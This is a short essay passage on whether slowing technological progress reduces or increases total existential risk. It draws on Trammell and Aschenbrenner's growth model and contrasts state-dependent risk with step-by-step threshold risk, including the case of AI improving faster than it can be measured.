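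A more fundamental objection is that slowing down could increase the total risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a danger that depends on the current state of technology, such as having nuclear weapons but no reliable way to prevent a war. At a risk of 0.2 percent a year, the total risk is about 18 percent if this state lasts 100 years and under 10 percent if it lasts 50. Richer societies can also afford to give up more consumption for safety, so growth may lead them to do so sooner.

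The argument for acceleration holds only if there is a safer future to reach and safety measures speed up along with everything else. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, dangerous technology accelerates but protection doesn't, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero.

It also applies less well to unknown thresholds, where the danger comes from taking each new step. If every step is like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, taking the steps faster doesn't change the total risk, but stopping earlier reduces it. Speed adds to the danger if it leaves less time to notice trouble and respond. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration can raise the total risk when it contributes directly to the danger, as it would if AI improved faster than people could measure it.
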